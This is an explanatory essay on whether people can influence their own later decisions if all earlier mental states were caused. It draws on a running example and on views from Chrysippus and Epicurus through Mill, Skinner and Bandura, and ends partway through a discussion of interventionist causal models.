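# Can Agents Influence Their Own Future Decisions If Every Earlier State of Mind Was Caused?

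## What it means to influence one's own later decisions

People plan, make resolutions and train themselves out of habits, and they assume that doing so affects what they later decide. Self-influence occurs when an agent's earlier thoughts, plans or acts make a difference to the same agent's later decisions. But those earlier thoughts also have causes, which eventually lead back to things outside the person, such as parents, accidents and events before birth. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how much self-influence is possible given these outside causes, and psychologists and neuroscientists now test parts of the question.

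A small case is enough to work with. On Sunday Mara resolves to refuse Friday's card game, and on Friday she refuses. Her resolution came from her upbringing and from a bad loss last month. Did Mara influence her own decision? Someone who says yes might mean any of four things:

1. **The causal claim.** The state Mara was in on Sunday helped cause Friday's decision.
2. **The agency claim.** Mara did this, and not merely something in her.
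3. **The source claim.** Mara is the ultimate source of the decision, meaning an origin that does not itself result from anything outside her control.
4. **The accuracy claim.** Mara's sense of self-direction, her experience of deliberately steering her own thoughts and decisions, is accurate.

### How the four claims come apart

The causal claim is the most modest of these, and it could still be false. Suppose Mara had made no resolution on Sunday and everything else had stayed the same. She might still have refused to play on Friday. Last month's loss may have frightened her so badly that she would have turned down any game for half a year. In that case the loss caused both the resolution and the refusal, and the resolution had no effect on the refusal. Researchers draw causal graphs to distinguish such possibilities. Or she may have forgotten the resolution by Tuesday and refused because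 she had a headache. In both cases the causal claim is false because her refusal didn't depend on the resolution, regardless of whether the resolution itself had causes.

Even if what happened on Friday did depend on Mara's state on Sunday, the dependence might have had little to do with her as an agent. In *Free Will*, a survey of recent research, Waller (2019) imagines a woman called Jan who barges into a group of pedestrians, knocking over an elderly person who is seriously injured. Jan did this if she knowingly ran into the crowd because she was late for a play, but not if her body moved because of a seizure. Something similar could happen to Mara. Suppose the loss left her with nausea at the sight of cards. On Sunday she opens a drawer, sees a deck and feels ill, which strengthens the association. On Friday the nausea returns and she makes her excuses. Her state on Sunday helped cause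 what happened on Friday, but she neither made a resolution nor guided what happened.

In the original story Mara did resolve, so we can grant the agency claim as well, but that is far from enough to establish the source claim. Waller separates control over a decision from control over the psychological features that inform it, and reserves the word "ultimacy" for the latter. Mara may have had plenty of control over her decision. For ultimacy she would also need control over whatever made Sunday's resolution look sensible to her, such as her caution or her dislike of breaking her word. Perhaps she cultivated the caution herself, but then she had some earlier reason to cultivate it. The same problem arises for that reason, and some philosophers conclude from this regress that nobody could ever be an ultimate source.

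One of them is Galen Strawson, whose position shows that a person can consistently accept the causal claim and reject the source claim. In *Luck swallows everything* (Times Higher Education, 1998), Strawson grants that people can change the way they are in certain respects, but denies that they can do so in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for how they are. How people go about changing, and how well it works, will depend on what heredity and experience have already made of them. So Strawson can agree that Mara's resolution kept her from the card table, and add that she was lucky to be the sort of person who makes and keeps such a resolution.

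It is harder to say what the accuracy claim requires, because it is unclear what the sense of self-direction represents. If Mara's experience on Friday amounts to "I am refusing because I resolved to", it is accurate whenever the causal and agency claims are true. If it amounts to "this began with me and with nothing before me", the source claim must be true too. The strength of the feeling does not help to decide whether it is accurate. Strawson describes a shopper on the evening of a national holiday who has one £10 note left and is on the way to buy the last cake in the shop, which costs £10. Someone on the steps is collecting for the charity Oxfam, and it seems completely clear to the shopper that the choice between buying the cake and donating is open. Strawson observes that this impression persists even in someone who believes that the past has already settled the choice, and even in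 someone who accepts Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility. Because the feeling persists whatever a person believes about the source claim, it is poor evidence for that claim.

### Caused, determined and fated

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Kadri Vihvelin's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives the standard formulation, which is that a complete description of the world at one moment, together with all the laws of nature, logically entails everything true of the world at every other moment. On this view, the facts about some day a century before Mara's birth, together with the laws, entail that she refuses that Friday. Waller, borrowing from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues, pictures a universe that starts over and over from identical conditions under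 identical laws. Mara resolves and refuses in every run. It can still be true that she would have played on Friday if something earlier had been different, for instance if she had won last month.

Determinism is a stronger claim than that everything has a cause. Older writers treated the two as the same, which Vihvelin warns against. If the laws of nature are probabilistic, a bad loss could make a resolution much more likely without guaranteeing it, and the loss would still be a cause. So nothing in Mara's story shows that determinism is true, and if physicists established that it is false, her upbringing and her loss would still be among the causes of what she did.

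Fatalism is a different view, on which an outcome will come about whatever anyone decides or does. A fatalist about Friday thinks that Mara will stay away from the game whether she resolves to stay away, resolves to go, or never thinks about it. Philosophers now more often use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything except what they actually do, as Hugh Rice explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, but the "whatever anyone does" version is the one that would make resolutions pointless. That version is sometimes true on a small scale. If snow closes the only road on Friday, Mara will not play, whatever she decides.

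Many people infer fatalism from determinism. The eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along with or without his consent. According to Vihvelin, compatibilists and incompatibilists widely agree that the inference is a mistake. An ancient puzzle called the Idle Argument contains the same error. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover with or without a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor cannot help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover *by* seeing the doctor. The twentieth-century philosopher R. E. Hobart made the point more generally: "Determinism says that my morrow is determined through my struggle" (quoted in Russell 2000, *Compatibilist-Fatalism*). In Mara's case, last month's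 loss may lead to Friday's refusal by way of Sunday's resolution, and without that resolution she might not refuse.

That reply supports the causal claim but not the source claim, and Paul Russell thinks compatibilists have been too quick to stop there. They refute what he calls contributory fate, in which an agent's deliberation contributes nothing. Incompatibilists are usually worried about origination fate, in which an agent's character and conduct do not originate with the agent. Showing that Mara's deliberation affects her later conduct does not answer this worry. Under determinism, she escapes contributory fate but remains subject to origination fate. Russell's own proposal, which had little appeal for either camp, is that compatibilists should admit this and still hold people responsible.

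### Freedom, and what Mara deserves

Compatibilism is the view that free and responsible choice can exist under determinism. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true, only that its truth would not by itself take away anything Mara needs to be free. They think constraint would, and Strawson describes them as looking for things like guns, drugs, psychological compulsions and post-hypnotic commands. If a friend had threatened Mara, or if she had been a compulsive gambler whom no resolution could stop, they would have doubts about how free she was on Friday. They are not troubled by the fact that her caution has a history. On Harry Frankfurt's well-known version, she has free will if she wants to be moved by the motives that do move her. She would seem to qualify if she refused the game because of her own resolution and was glad that it moved her. Compatibilists do not usually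 say that Mara is the ultimate source of her decision, and they say that freedom does not require her to be.

Incompatibilism is the view that free and responsible choice cannot exist under determinism. There are two main arguments for it. The first relies on the source claim that the causes of Mara's refusal reach back beyond her, so the refusal is not hers in the way that responsibility requires. The second is that, given the entire past and the laws of nature, refusing was the only thing Mara could do on Friday, so she never had a real choice between refusing and playing. As Vihvelin points out, someone who accepts either argument can concede that deliberation and choice are causally effective. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), hold that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Others, called hard determinists, hold that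 determinism is true and that people therefore lack free will.

Source scepticism is the view that no one is the source of their choices in the way that deserved praise or blame requires. Gregg Caruso, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), explains "deserved" with Derk Pereboom's notion of *basic* desert: an agent deserves praise or blame just because they did something while understanding its moral status, and not because praising or blaming them will do some good. As a test, Caruso imagines an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards after death, when a reward can no longer encourage anybody. The sceptic says it would not be fitting for the judge to give Mara a little extra for that Friday, or to punish her if she had gone to the game and lost the rent.

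Source sceptics can still agree that the refusal reflects who Mara is, and they can ask her why she did it and expect an answer. They can also accept that she takes charge of her own gambling, much as someone takes charge of organising a conference. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom reject some backward-looking parts of holding people responsible but keep the parts that aim at mending relationships and at the moral formation of wrongdoers. The scepticism need not rest on determinism, since Pereboom's version, hard incompatibilism, is that people lack basic desert whether or not the world is deterministic. Such scepticism is a minority position. According to PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism*, most philosophers believe that almost all normal human beings have free will.

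### Why a dose of chance does not make Mara the origin

If the problem is a chain of causes running back past Mara's birth, one apparent solution is to break the chain. Suppose it includes an event, perhaps in her brain on Friday evening, that earlier events did not determine. Then the distant past no longer guarantees that she refuses.

Peter van Inwagen devised a thought experiment, retold by Caruso, that shows the problem with stopping there. God rolls history back to the moment before Mara answers and replays it many times. She refuses in some replays and plays in others, although everything about her up to that moment, including the resolution and the memory of the loss, is identical in all of them. So nothing she is or has done ensures which way a given replay goes, and it begins to look like luck that she actually refused on Friday. Putting the chance event earlier does not help. If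 an undetermined event on Sunday tipped her into making the resolution, the chain has a starting point that the past did not fix, but that starting point is the chance event rather than Mara. Strawson thinks it absurd that random factors, for which a person is by hypothesis not responsible, could add to that person's ultimate responsibility. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes the related argument that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as free.

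Most libertarian replies say that chance alone was never supposed to make a decision the agent's own. Robert Kane wants the causal chain to end in the agent's own choices, decisions or efforts. Roderick Chisholm held that each person, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved", a cause that nothing else causes to act. On accounts like these, indeterminism only allows the decision to be Mara's, and something further has to make it hers. Philosophers still dispute whether anything can.

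A few go further and hold that free actions have no causes at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* presents one argument for this view, that an action cannot have been up to the agent if prior events caused it, even without determining it. Mara's resolution is a prior event, so by this reasoning, if it caused Friday's decision, the decision was not up to her. Oddly, she would then be less free the better her resolutions worked.

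### Which evidence bears on which claim

Experiments can test the causal claim. An experimenter can ask a randomly chosen half of a group to form a plan, leave the other half alone, and compare what the two halves do later. Because people are assigned at random, a fright like Mara's should be about equally common in both halves, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them. If brain recordings showed that the neural process behind a choice is complete before any conscious resolve could affect it, then conscious resolve would have less influence than people suppose. Vihvelin rightly distinguishes this threat from determinism, because conscious plans could be useless in an undetermined world and highly effective in a determined one.

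No such study bears on the source claim. If a scientist found a further cause of Mara's resolution, that would only add to the causes the example already grants, and a gap in the causes would be chance, which would not by itself make Mara the source. The source claim therefore depends on arguments about what being a source would require and whether desert depends on it. The agency claim also rests mainly on argument. Facts matter to it (whether Jan had a seizure is a medical question), but no measurement will reveal how much in a person has to be working properly before the person counts as having acted.

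Studies of belief bear on the accuracy claim. Psychologists can ask people what they think their sense of self-direction indicates, and whether they take "your choice had causes" to mean "your choice made no difference". The answers cannot show whether the sense is correct, but they can show how much would have to be true for it to be correct. Mara's experience on Friday is far less likely to be mistaken if she felt only that she was keeping Sunday's resolution.

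## The dispute over self-made character, from Chrysippus to Bandura

Mara's resolution concerned a single Friday. People also try to change their characters, so that many later decisions come out differently without a fresh resolution each time. In *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), Cicero describes Stilpo, a philosopher from Megara with a strong natural taste for wine and women. Stilpo's friends said he had used philosophy to control these tendencies so thoroughly that nobody ever saw a trace of them. Cicero tells a similar story about Socrates. A man named Zopyrus, who claimed to read character from people's bodies, called Socrates dull and lecherous, which made Socrates's friend Alcibiades laugh. Cicero accepts that such vices may have natural causes. But he says getting rid of them takes will, study and discipline, and he complains that a doctrine of universal fate leaves no room for those.

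Later writers on the question rarely doubted that people like Stilpo exist, but they disagreed about what follows if his will and discipline had causes too.

### Chrysippus and the doctor

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but also thought people control their own plans and decisions, according to Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany of the second century AD. Gellius reports that Chrysippus defined fate as an eternal, unalterable and unbroken chain of circumstances and consequences, which seems to leave him open to Cicero's complaint.

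The Idle Argument, or Lazy Argument, was a well-known reason for thinking that nobody could hold both views. It is the previous section's puzzle about the patient who sees no point in calling a doctor because fate has already settled whether he will recover. In the Logic Museum's parallel Latin and English text of *On Fate*, Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It is no stronger or weaker if it starts from "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover". He also remarks that anyone who followed it would do nothing.

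Chrysippus's answer, that you may be fated to recover by seeing the doctor, rests on a distinction between simple and complex facts. "Socrates will die on such a day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because Laius can have a son only if he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, Milo can wrestle at Olympia only if he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such linked events "condestinate", meaning fated together, and counted calling the doctor and recovering among them.

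Wrestling is impossible without an opponent, but plenty of people recover without a doctor, so these examples do not show that the patient needs one. Chrysippus does show that the Idle Argument gives the patient no reason to go without one, because "you will recover" does not imply "you would recover even if nobody treated you". Whether treatment helps is a medical question, and a believer in fate can ask it like anyone else. Similarly, Stilpo may have been fated to end up sober, but that is no reason to think he could have done so without philosophy.

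Carneades, who led the sceptical Academy in the second century BC, also thought little of the Idle Argument, and he raised a different objection to the Stoics. He argued that if everything happens through antecedent causes, all events belong to one closely knit web, so necessity brings everything about and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades can allow that the patient's call to the doctor led to the recovery, because his objection is that the call also came from the web of causes. In Paul Russell's terms, this is a charge of origination fate, while the Idle Argument is a charge of contributory fate.

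Chrysippus was dead by then, but he had left an answer to objections of this kind. He distinguished principal causes from auxiliary ones. In Cicero's account of his comparison, someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its own nature. Similarly, an object strikes our senses and leaves an impression, but what we make of the impression depends on us. Suppose a friend invites both Mara and a keen gambler to the card game. They respond differently to the same invitation because their characters differ.

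A cylinder doesn't choose its shape, which is an obvious problem for the comparison. Cicero thought Chrysippus wanted to find a middle position between fate and freedom but kept sliding back into necessity despite himself. That seems a little harsh, since the comparison does explain how a decision can depend on the person who makes it even though something outside triggers it. But it leaves out what is interesting about Stilpo, who seems to have changed his own character. Epicurus, an older contemporary of Chrysippus, had more to say about how a person could do that.

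### Epicurus and the beliefs people make their own

Epicurus's main work, *On Nature*, ran to thirty-seven books, most of which have perished. Parts of the book on human development (scholars usually number it 25) survive in three charred papyrus copies from Herculaneum, all of them full of gaps. Bobzien (2006), in *Moral responsibility and moral development in Epicurus' philosophy*, finds three factors in it that explain what people do:

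- **The original constitution** is the package of soul atoms that a person is born with. Someone with many fire-like atoms angers easily, and someone with many air-like atoms frightens easily.
- **The environment** affects people mostly through perception.
- **"The cause from ourselves"** is Epicurus's own phrase, and the surviving text never directly explains it.

For Epicurus, as long as constitution and environment together determine everything a person does, the person acts from necessity and is not open to blame. Bobzien illustrates this with a toddler, Tina, who throws a tantrum over a toy. Presumably Tina is not to blame, but she would be if she still threw tantrums over trivial things as an adult. Epicurus therefore needs to explain what changes as she grows up.

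On Bobzien's reading, Tina has changed by acquiring beliefs of her own. Children take in opinions from parents, teachers and friends without questioning them, and these opinions shape what they fear and want. At some stage of growing up, they become able to consciously adopt a thought that doesn't fit those opinions or their inborn temperament. The thought then becomes a lasting part of the mind and changes their emotions and desires, and through those their actions. Bobzien proposes that people become causes of their actions when they can do this. She leaves open whether this happens at one moment or gradually, but finds the gradual version more exciting and closer to the truth.

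Her main example is fear of thunder. A man with plenty of air-like atoms has grown up believing that the gods hurl lightning at sinners. Whenever a storm comes he hides under a blanket, and hiding does nothing to change him, so next time he hides again. Then he learns that the gods don't concern themselves with earthly events. Telling himself this once won't cure him, because his beliefs are connected to one another. He has to go over as many of the arguments as possible, repeatedly, especially when the clouds get darker. Eventually the new belief holds firm and he stops hiding. This would explain why the Epicureans memorised their doctrines, and why their Roman follower Lucretius gave some twenty-nine proofs that the soul is mortal when one good proof might seem enough.

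So the man's earlier efforts affect his later conduct, which is a fairly pure form of self-influence. The account doesn't require that he could have acted differently when the thunder clapped. Bobzien thinks Epicurus held that a person in the same overall state of mind, facing the same stimulus, would react the same way every time. On this reading, nobody can decide out of character on the spot, and people can react better only if they have changed their dispositions beforehand.

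David Sedley had earlier read the same papyri very differently. His *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism* (1983) argues that Epicurus was attacking determinism itself, in the form held by followers of the atomist Democritus, who treated human judgments and impulses as nothing but the motion of atoms. Sedley's Epicurus thinks that a grown person has a self over and above the atoms, and that this self can redirect them. It can do so because of the swerve, a tiny sideways movement of atoms at no fixed place or time, which Epicurus added to the older atomic theory. With the swerve, the laws of physics settle only roughly where an atom goes next. Volition, which on this reading is not a physical cause, then selects among the paths that physics has left open.

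Much depends on a few damaged lines, which describe a development in the mind that becomes somewhat distinct from the atoms. Scholars disagree about how it is distinct. Sedley reads the phrase as "in a transcendent way", which suggests a self that stands above its atoms. Bobzien prefers "in a way that pertains to judgement", which suggests a person thinking a belief through. She admits that she does not know exactly what the passage means, and Sedley calls his own reading of a nearby word very conjectural. Bobzien keeps a more modest role for the swerve, which is to make it possible for a person's mental constitution to change in response to outside influences.

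Epicurus's argument against the determinist is clearer than his positive theory. A determinist who argues for determinism credits himself with reasoning well and faults his opponent for reasoning badly, so he treats both as responsible for what they think. He may reply that he was necessitated to argue this way, and say the same about that reply, and so on without end, but at each step he still assigns credit and blame. Epicurus also seems to think that a determinist could not consistently try to dissuade anyone from anything. Sedley, who is generally sympathetic to Epicurus, disagrees. A determinist might regard other people as automata and still exhort them, because the exhortation would be one more cause of what they do, as Chrysippus could have said about calling the doctor.

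If Sedley is right about what Epicurus meant, Epicurus must also explain why volition selects one open path and not another. If the person's character explains it, the choice depends on how that character developed, and the swerve adds little. If nothing explains it, the selection looks like the sort of luck discussed in the previous section as a problem for libertarians. Carneades advised the Epicureans to drop the swerve and say instead that a voluntary movement of the mind is caused by its own nature, much as an atom falls because of its own weight, and needs no earlier external cause. Sedley calls this advice highly intelligent. But atoms have always had weight, whereas Epicurus thought that people become causes of their actions only as they grow up, so we can still ask how an adult's mind got its nature.

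Epicurus thought that people change their character partly with the help of others. Bobzien cites a letter in which Seneca reports that Epicurus sorted learners into three groups. Some find their own way to tranquillity, some, such as his friend Metrodorus, need a guide, and others, such as Hermarchus, need someone to push them along. Bobzien compares a calm child born into a family of Epicureans with a hot-tempered youth whose society teaches superstition. The youth will find tranquillity much harder to reach and will probably deserve blame for more of what he does. She finds no sign that this worried Epicurus or, as far as she knows, any other ancient philosopher, though it worried many people later.

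### Leibniz and acting ahead of time

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s, Leibniz has two characters discuss John Locke's *Essay* section by section. Philalethes presents Locke's views and Theophilus presents Leibniz's. Philalethes describes people who want to be free to choose what they will, as well as to do it. He objects that an act of will would be free in their sense only if it depended on another act of will, and that one on another, without end, because any act at which the series stopped would be unfree.

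Leibniz accepts the regress, saying that we will to do things rather than will to will. But he adds that our voluntary actions often prepare the way for other voluntary actions, and he compares willing with believing. We cannot start believing something today just because we would like to, but we can act now so that we eventually believe it, for instance by spending time with people who believe it, reading the books that support it and ignoring everything from the other side. The same method works on the will. Leibniz does not think it always improves people. Mostly they do it without noticing, and bring about their own "conversion or perversion" depending on how things have gone for them.

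This makes the regress a much weaker objection to self-influence. Mara only needs to do something on Sunday that affects what she will want on Friday, such as arranging supper with a friend who finds gambling dull. The regress would matter if she had to control her Friday wish with another wish on Friday, and that one with yet another.

Leibniz bases his practical advice on an explanation of why people fail to follow their better judgment. Locke had described a drunkard who knows he is losing his health and money and resolves between drinking hours to stop, but goes back to the tavern at the usual time because he misses his companions. According to Leibniz, the drunkard's wish for a drink is vivid, while his better judgment consists largely of "blind thoughts", which are words and symbols without any feeling attached. He thinks "my health will suffer" much as people do algebra, without picturing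 what the symbols stand for.

One remedy is to make the words vivid, and Leibniz thinks education should begin this early by describing real goods and evils in detail that people can feel. Someone who missed such an education can still seek out rational pleasures to set against those of the senses. Another remedy is to change one's circumstances. Leibniz advises someone in love to go on a voyage to get over it, and someone in bad company to spend time in seclusion. For those whose interests are dangerous, he recommends harmless ones, such as farming, gardening, collecting curiosities or doing experiments. The voyage is an early example of precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option one expects to find tempting later.

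Leibniz also recommends that people make laws for themselves when they are in a good frame of mind and then carry them out strictly, even after the reasons have faded into blind thoughts. He summarizes this in two instructions, "Think about it carefully!" and "Remember!" A firmly adopted rule has some force of its own because people feel uneasy when they break it. Leibniz hopes that, with enough practice, a reformed person would be as uneasy about breaking a good rule as the drunkard is about missing the tavern.

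Leibniz objects to Locke's claim that people can suspend any desire while they examine it. He argues that a desire gives way only if something opposes it, and that people cannot produce an opposing desire at will. They can turn their minds to something else, but during a strong passion they may not think of doing so. He again advises people to prepare, by getting used to withdrawing into themselves now and then and asking "Why am I here?" or "Where am I going?", so that they already have the habit when they need it. He compares the mind to a meeting in which a clever organiser gets one side a majority by choosing the order of the votes. The mind has to arrange such things beforehand, because there is no time once a passion has taken hold.

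Leibniz claims that by such methods "we become masters of ourselves", but he does not mean that anybody escapes causation. He thinks a perfect mind that knew everything going on inside and outside a person could predict what that person would do. He denies only that this makes the action necessary, since in his view reasons "incline without necessitating". So his account of self-mastery would suit most compatibilists. It would also suit somebody who rejects the source claim, because the programme begins when a person happens to be in a good frame of mind. Leibniz advises people to seize their good impulses as though God were calling them, but he has no method for producing the first one.

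### Mill and the wish to change

A follower of Robert Owen would have noticed that gap. Owen was a cotton manufacturer and social reformer who taught that circumstances form people's characters for them, and Owenites concluded that it makes little sense to blame anyone for a bad character. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill argues with the Owenites about whether people can change their own characters.

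Mill argues that the people who brought us up could not give us a character simply by willing it. They had direct power only over their own actions, so they shaped us indirectly, by choosing to place us under the influence of certain circumstances. When our habits are not too deeply fixed, we can change ourselves in the same way, by placing ourselves under the influence of different circumstances. Mill concludes that we are exactly as capable of making our own character, *if we will*, as other people are of making it for us.

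The Owenite replies that saying "if we will" concedes the point, because the will to alter our character comes only from external causes, not from our own efforts.

Mill agrees ("Most true") and adds that nothing can dislodge an Owenite who stops there. He thinks we help form our own character, but the wish to do so is formed for us. That wish comes from experience, either of the painful consequences of the character we already had or of some strong admiration or aspiration that was "accidentally aroused". He says that our physical make-up is generally not the source, and that education is not the whole source. Mara, for example, wants to stop gambling because it cost her a lot of money last month, and she did not lose the money on purpose to improve her character.

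Mill can make this concession because he thinks it does no practical harm. He distinguishes the belief that we have no power to alter our character from the belief that we will not use that power unless we want to. Only the first belief is discouraging, and it can only discourage someone who already wants to change. Such a person already has the wish that the Owenite says must come from outside.

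This is a good answer to someone who thinks "my character was made for me, so I may as well give up". Mara has the wish to change, however she came by it, and she needs to know whether acting on it will work. The Owenite has given no reason to think it won't. Mill does see one way a false theory could do damage. If people think change is impracticable, they may never form the wish. So people's beliefs about self-influence affect how much of it they manage. Psychologists have since tried to test this empirical claim.

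Mill has much less to offer on blame. Suppose Mara's brother also gambles, but has never had a bad loss and has never wanted to stop. By Mill's own account, nobody gave him that wish, and he could not have given it to himself. The distinction between lacking a power and not wanting to use it may be sound, but it does not explain why he deserves blame for not wanting to. Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility starts from much the same point Mill concedes here.

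Mill instead describes the feeling of moral freedom as the feeling that we could modify our character if we wished. On this view, the sense of self-direction does not include a sense of being an uncaused origin. It could therefore be accurate even if the source claim is false, so long as people's efforts to change themselves sometimes succeed.

### Skinner, Bandura and "ultimate control"

A century later the psychologist B. F. Skinner took the Owenite's side of the argument. As a behaviourist, he tried to explain what people do by their surroundings and history, without treating thoughts or wishes as starting points. His *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) still has a chapter on self-control. He grants that a man may spend much of his time designing his own life, choosing his circumstances carefully and manipulating his daily environment extensively. Leibniz's lover on his voyage would be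 an example. This looks like a high order of self-determination. But it is also behaviour, Skinner continues, so we must account for it by other variables in the person's environment and history, and it is "these variables which provide the ultimate control."

The psychologist Albert Bandura, best known for his work on how people learn by watching others, spent much of his career opposing this picture. From the 1970s on he argued that influence runs in several directions. Surroundings affect what people think and do, but people also choose and alter their surroundings, and their goals and beliefs about what they can do affect both. In a 1989 article on human agency, he defined freedom as the exercise of self-influence, not merely the absence of constraint. He saw no conflict between this and determinism. In his view, self-influence affects action as deterministically as outside influences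 do, and this is why people can have some freedom.

Skinner and Bandura therefore agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both think that people rearrange their circumstances and behave differently as a result, and that the rearranging itself always has causes. If Mara leaves her money at home on Friday, both would expect her to be less likely to play, and would look to her past to explain why she left it there.

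Skinner and Bandura disagree about what an explanation of Mara's precautions should include. Skinner thinks it is complete only when it reaches the environment and history behind them. Bandura thinks such an explanation would leave out causes that matter, such as the standard she has set herself and her confidence that she can keep to it. He points out that people in the same surroundings fare differently, and that those skilled at managing their own motivation tend to do better. Skinner could answer that the skilled people must have had different histories, and no doubt they did. But if those histories work by giving people standards and skills, leaving out the standards and skills makes the explanation worse, much as it would be odd to explain a recovery by the events that led the patient to call the doctor and never mention the treatment.

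They also disagree about the direction of influence. Skinner traces behaviour back to the environment, and Bandura objects that earlier behaviour helped to produce the environment. Mara's friends are part of her surroundings, and she chose some of them. This is a fair objection to treating environments as things that simply happen to people, but it does not make Mara the ultimate source of what she does. The mutual influence between her behaviour and her surroundings had a beginning, and as a newborn she had chosen no friends. Bandura doesn't claim otherwise, and his definition of freedom requires only that self-influence be real.

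If by "ultimate control" Skinner means only that the causes of Mara's behaviour eventually lead outside her, then Mill had already agreed and Bandura has no reason to object. If he means that the outside causes have control and Mara's planning has none, he needs to show more than that her planning has causes. Her upbringing had causes too, since her parents raised her as they did partly because of how their own parents had treated them. If earlier causes take control away from Mara, they also take it away from her upbringing. Skinner could still stress the environment for the practical reason that a teacher or therapist can change somebody's surroundings directly and cannot do the same with a wish. But Mara can change her surroundings too, as Skinner's own chapter on self-control allows.

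## Whether a cause that was itself caused still makes a difference

Skinner's phrase "ultimate control" suggests that a cause loses its influence to whatever caused it. To check this, we need an account of influence. Scientists often use a practical one, in which a cause is something you could change in order to change something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories built on this idea. The best-known current version, interventionism, comes mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

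Roughly, a variable C causes a variable E if an intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention sets C from outside, overriding all of C's usual causes while leaving the rest of the causal system as it was. It must have no connection with E except through C. Suppose a friend gets Mara to make her resolution by telling her terrifying stories about debt. This is not a clean intervention on the resolution, because the terror might keep her away from cards even without the resolution.

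In an earlier theory of the same family, Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave free action the central role. That would be awkward here, because we would need to know which actions are free before we could say what causes what. Pearl's and Woodward's interventions do not have to be actions, since a coin toss or a thunderstorm can also set a variable.

Critics object that the definition is circular, because "intervention" is already a causal word. Many of them think this defeats the theory, according to Strandin, in *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*. Woodward answers that he never meant to reduce causation to something else, and that the theory is still useful for causal reasoning. This seems good enough for Mara's case. We want to know whether her resolution is a cause in the same sense as her upbringing, and we can find that out without knowing what causation ultimately consists in.

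### Mara's resolution in numbers

Suppose a cautious upbringing (U) raises the chance that Mara resolves on Sunday to refuse the game (R) from 0.2 to 0.8, and the resolution raises the chance that she refuses on Friday (F) from 0.3 to 0.7. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the upbringing affects Friday's decision only through the resolution, so the causal graph is the chain U → R → F.

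The effect of the resolution is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The effect of the upbringing is a little harder to calculate, because some people with a cautious upbringing never make the resolution and some people without one do. We can calculate it by imagining 200 people in Mara's position, half with each kind of upbringing.

| Upbringing | People | Resolve | Resolve and refuse | Don't resolve but refuse | All who refuse |
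|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 80 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Not cautious | 100 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

So the upbringing raises the chance of refusing from 0.38 to 0.62, an effect of 0.24. Multiplying the upbringing's effect on the resolution (0.6) by the resolution's effect on the refusal (0.4) gives the same figure. The biologist Sewall Wright also multiplied effects along a path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* treats his work in the 1920s as the start of the field.

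In this graph, the upbringing influences Friday by giving Mara a resolution that works. The resolution is a mediating cause, meaning one that was itself caused and through which earlier causes have their effect. If the resolution had no effect on Friday, the upbringing would have none either, because 0.6 × 0 = 0. So the upbringing's effect on Friday doesn't imply that the resolution had none.

The table also contains an example of screening off, which occurs when knowing an intermediate state makes earlier causes irrelevant to predicting the outcome. Among the resolvers, 56 of the 80 with a cautious upbringing refuse, as do 14 of the 20 without one, which is 70% in both groups. If you know that somebody resolved, learning about their childhood won't improve your guess about whether they will refuse on Friday. In symbols, P(F | R, U) = P(F | R). The upbringing is still a cause of the refusal,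 since it changes the probability of refusing. We should expect screening off when a cause acts only through R.

Now suppose a coin flip decides who makes the resolution. Modellers represent this by deleting every arrow pointing into R. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock 2018) describes this step. Upbringing no longer affects who resolves, but 70 of every 100 people assigned to resolve still refuse, as do 30 of every 100 others. The effect of the resolution is still 0.4 because it depends on the arrow leaving R, not on the arrows entering it.

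A real upbringing probably also affects Friday's choice in ways that don't depend on resolving. Suppose a cautious upbringing adds 0.1 to the chance of refusing, whether or not the person resolves. Resolvers would then refuse 78% of the time and non-resolvers 32%, a gap of 0.46. This gap overstates the effect of resolving, because more of the resolvers had the cautious upbringing. If the coin decided who resolved, the gap would return to 0.4. This is why experimenters assign people to plans at random instead of comparing people who already plan with people who don't.

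### The same case without chance

To see whether determinism changes this, we can remove the chance, so that R copies U and F copies R. Everyone with a cautious upbringing then resolves and refuses, and everyone else does neither.

Another graph fits these facts equally well. The original graph was a chain, but this one is a fork, in which the upbringing causes the resolution and separately causes the refusal. No arrow runs from the resolution to the refusal, so the resolution has no effect on the refusal.

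Observation alone can't distinguish the fork from the chain here, because everyone who resolves also had the upbringing and also refuses. Screening off doesn't help either, since U and R each predict the refusal perfectly and neither adds information once the other is known. With the earlier probabilities, observation could have helped, because in a fork upbringing would still predict refusal among people who had all resolved. Here, an intervention on R can distinguish the two. Suppose we prevent the resolution from forming in someone with a cautious upbringing. She will play on Friday if the chain is right, but still refuse if the fork is right.

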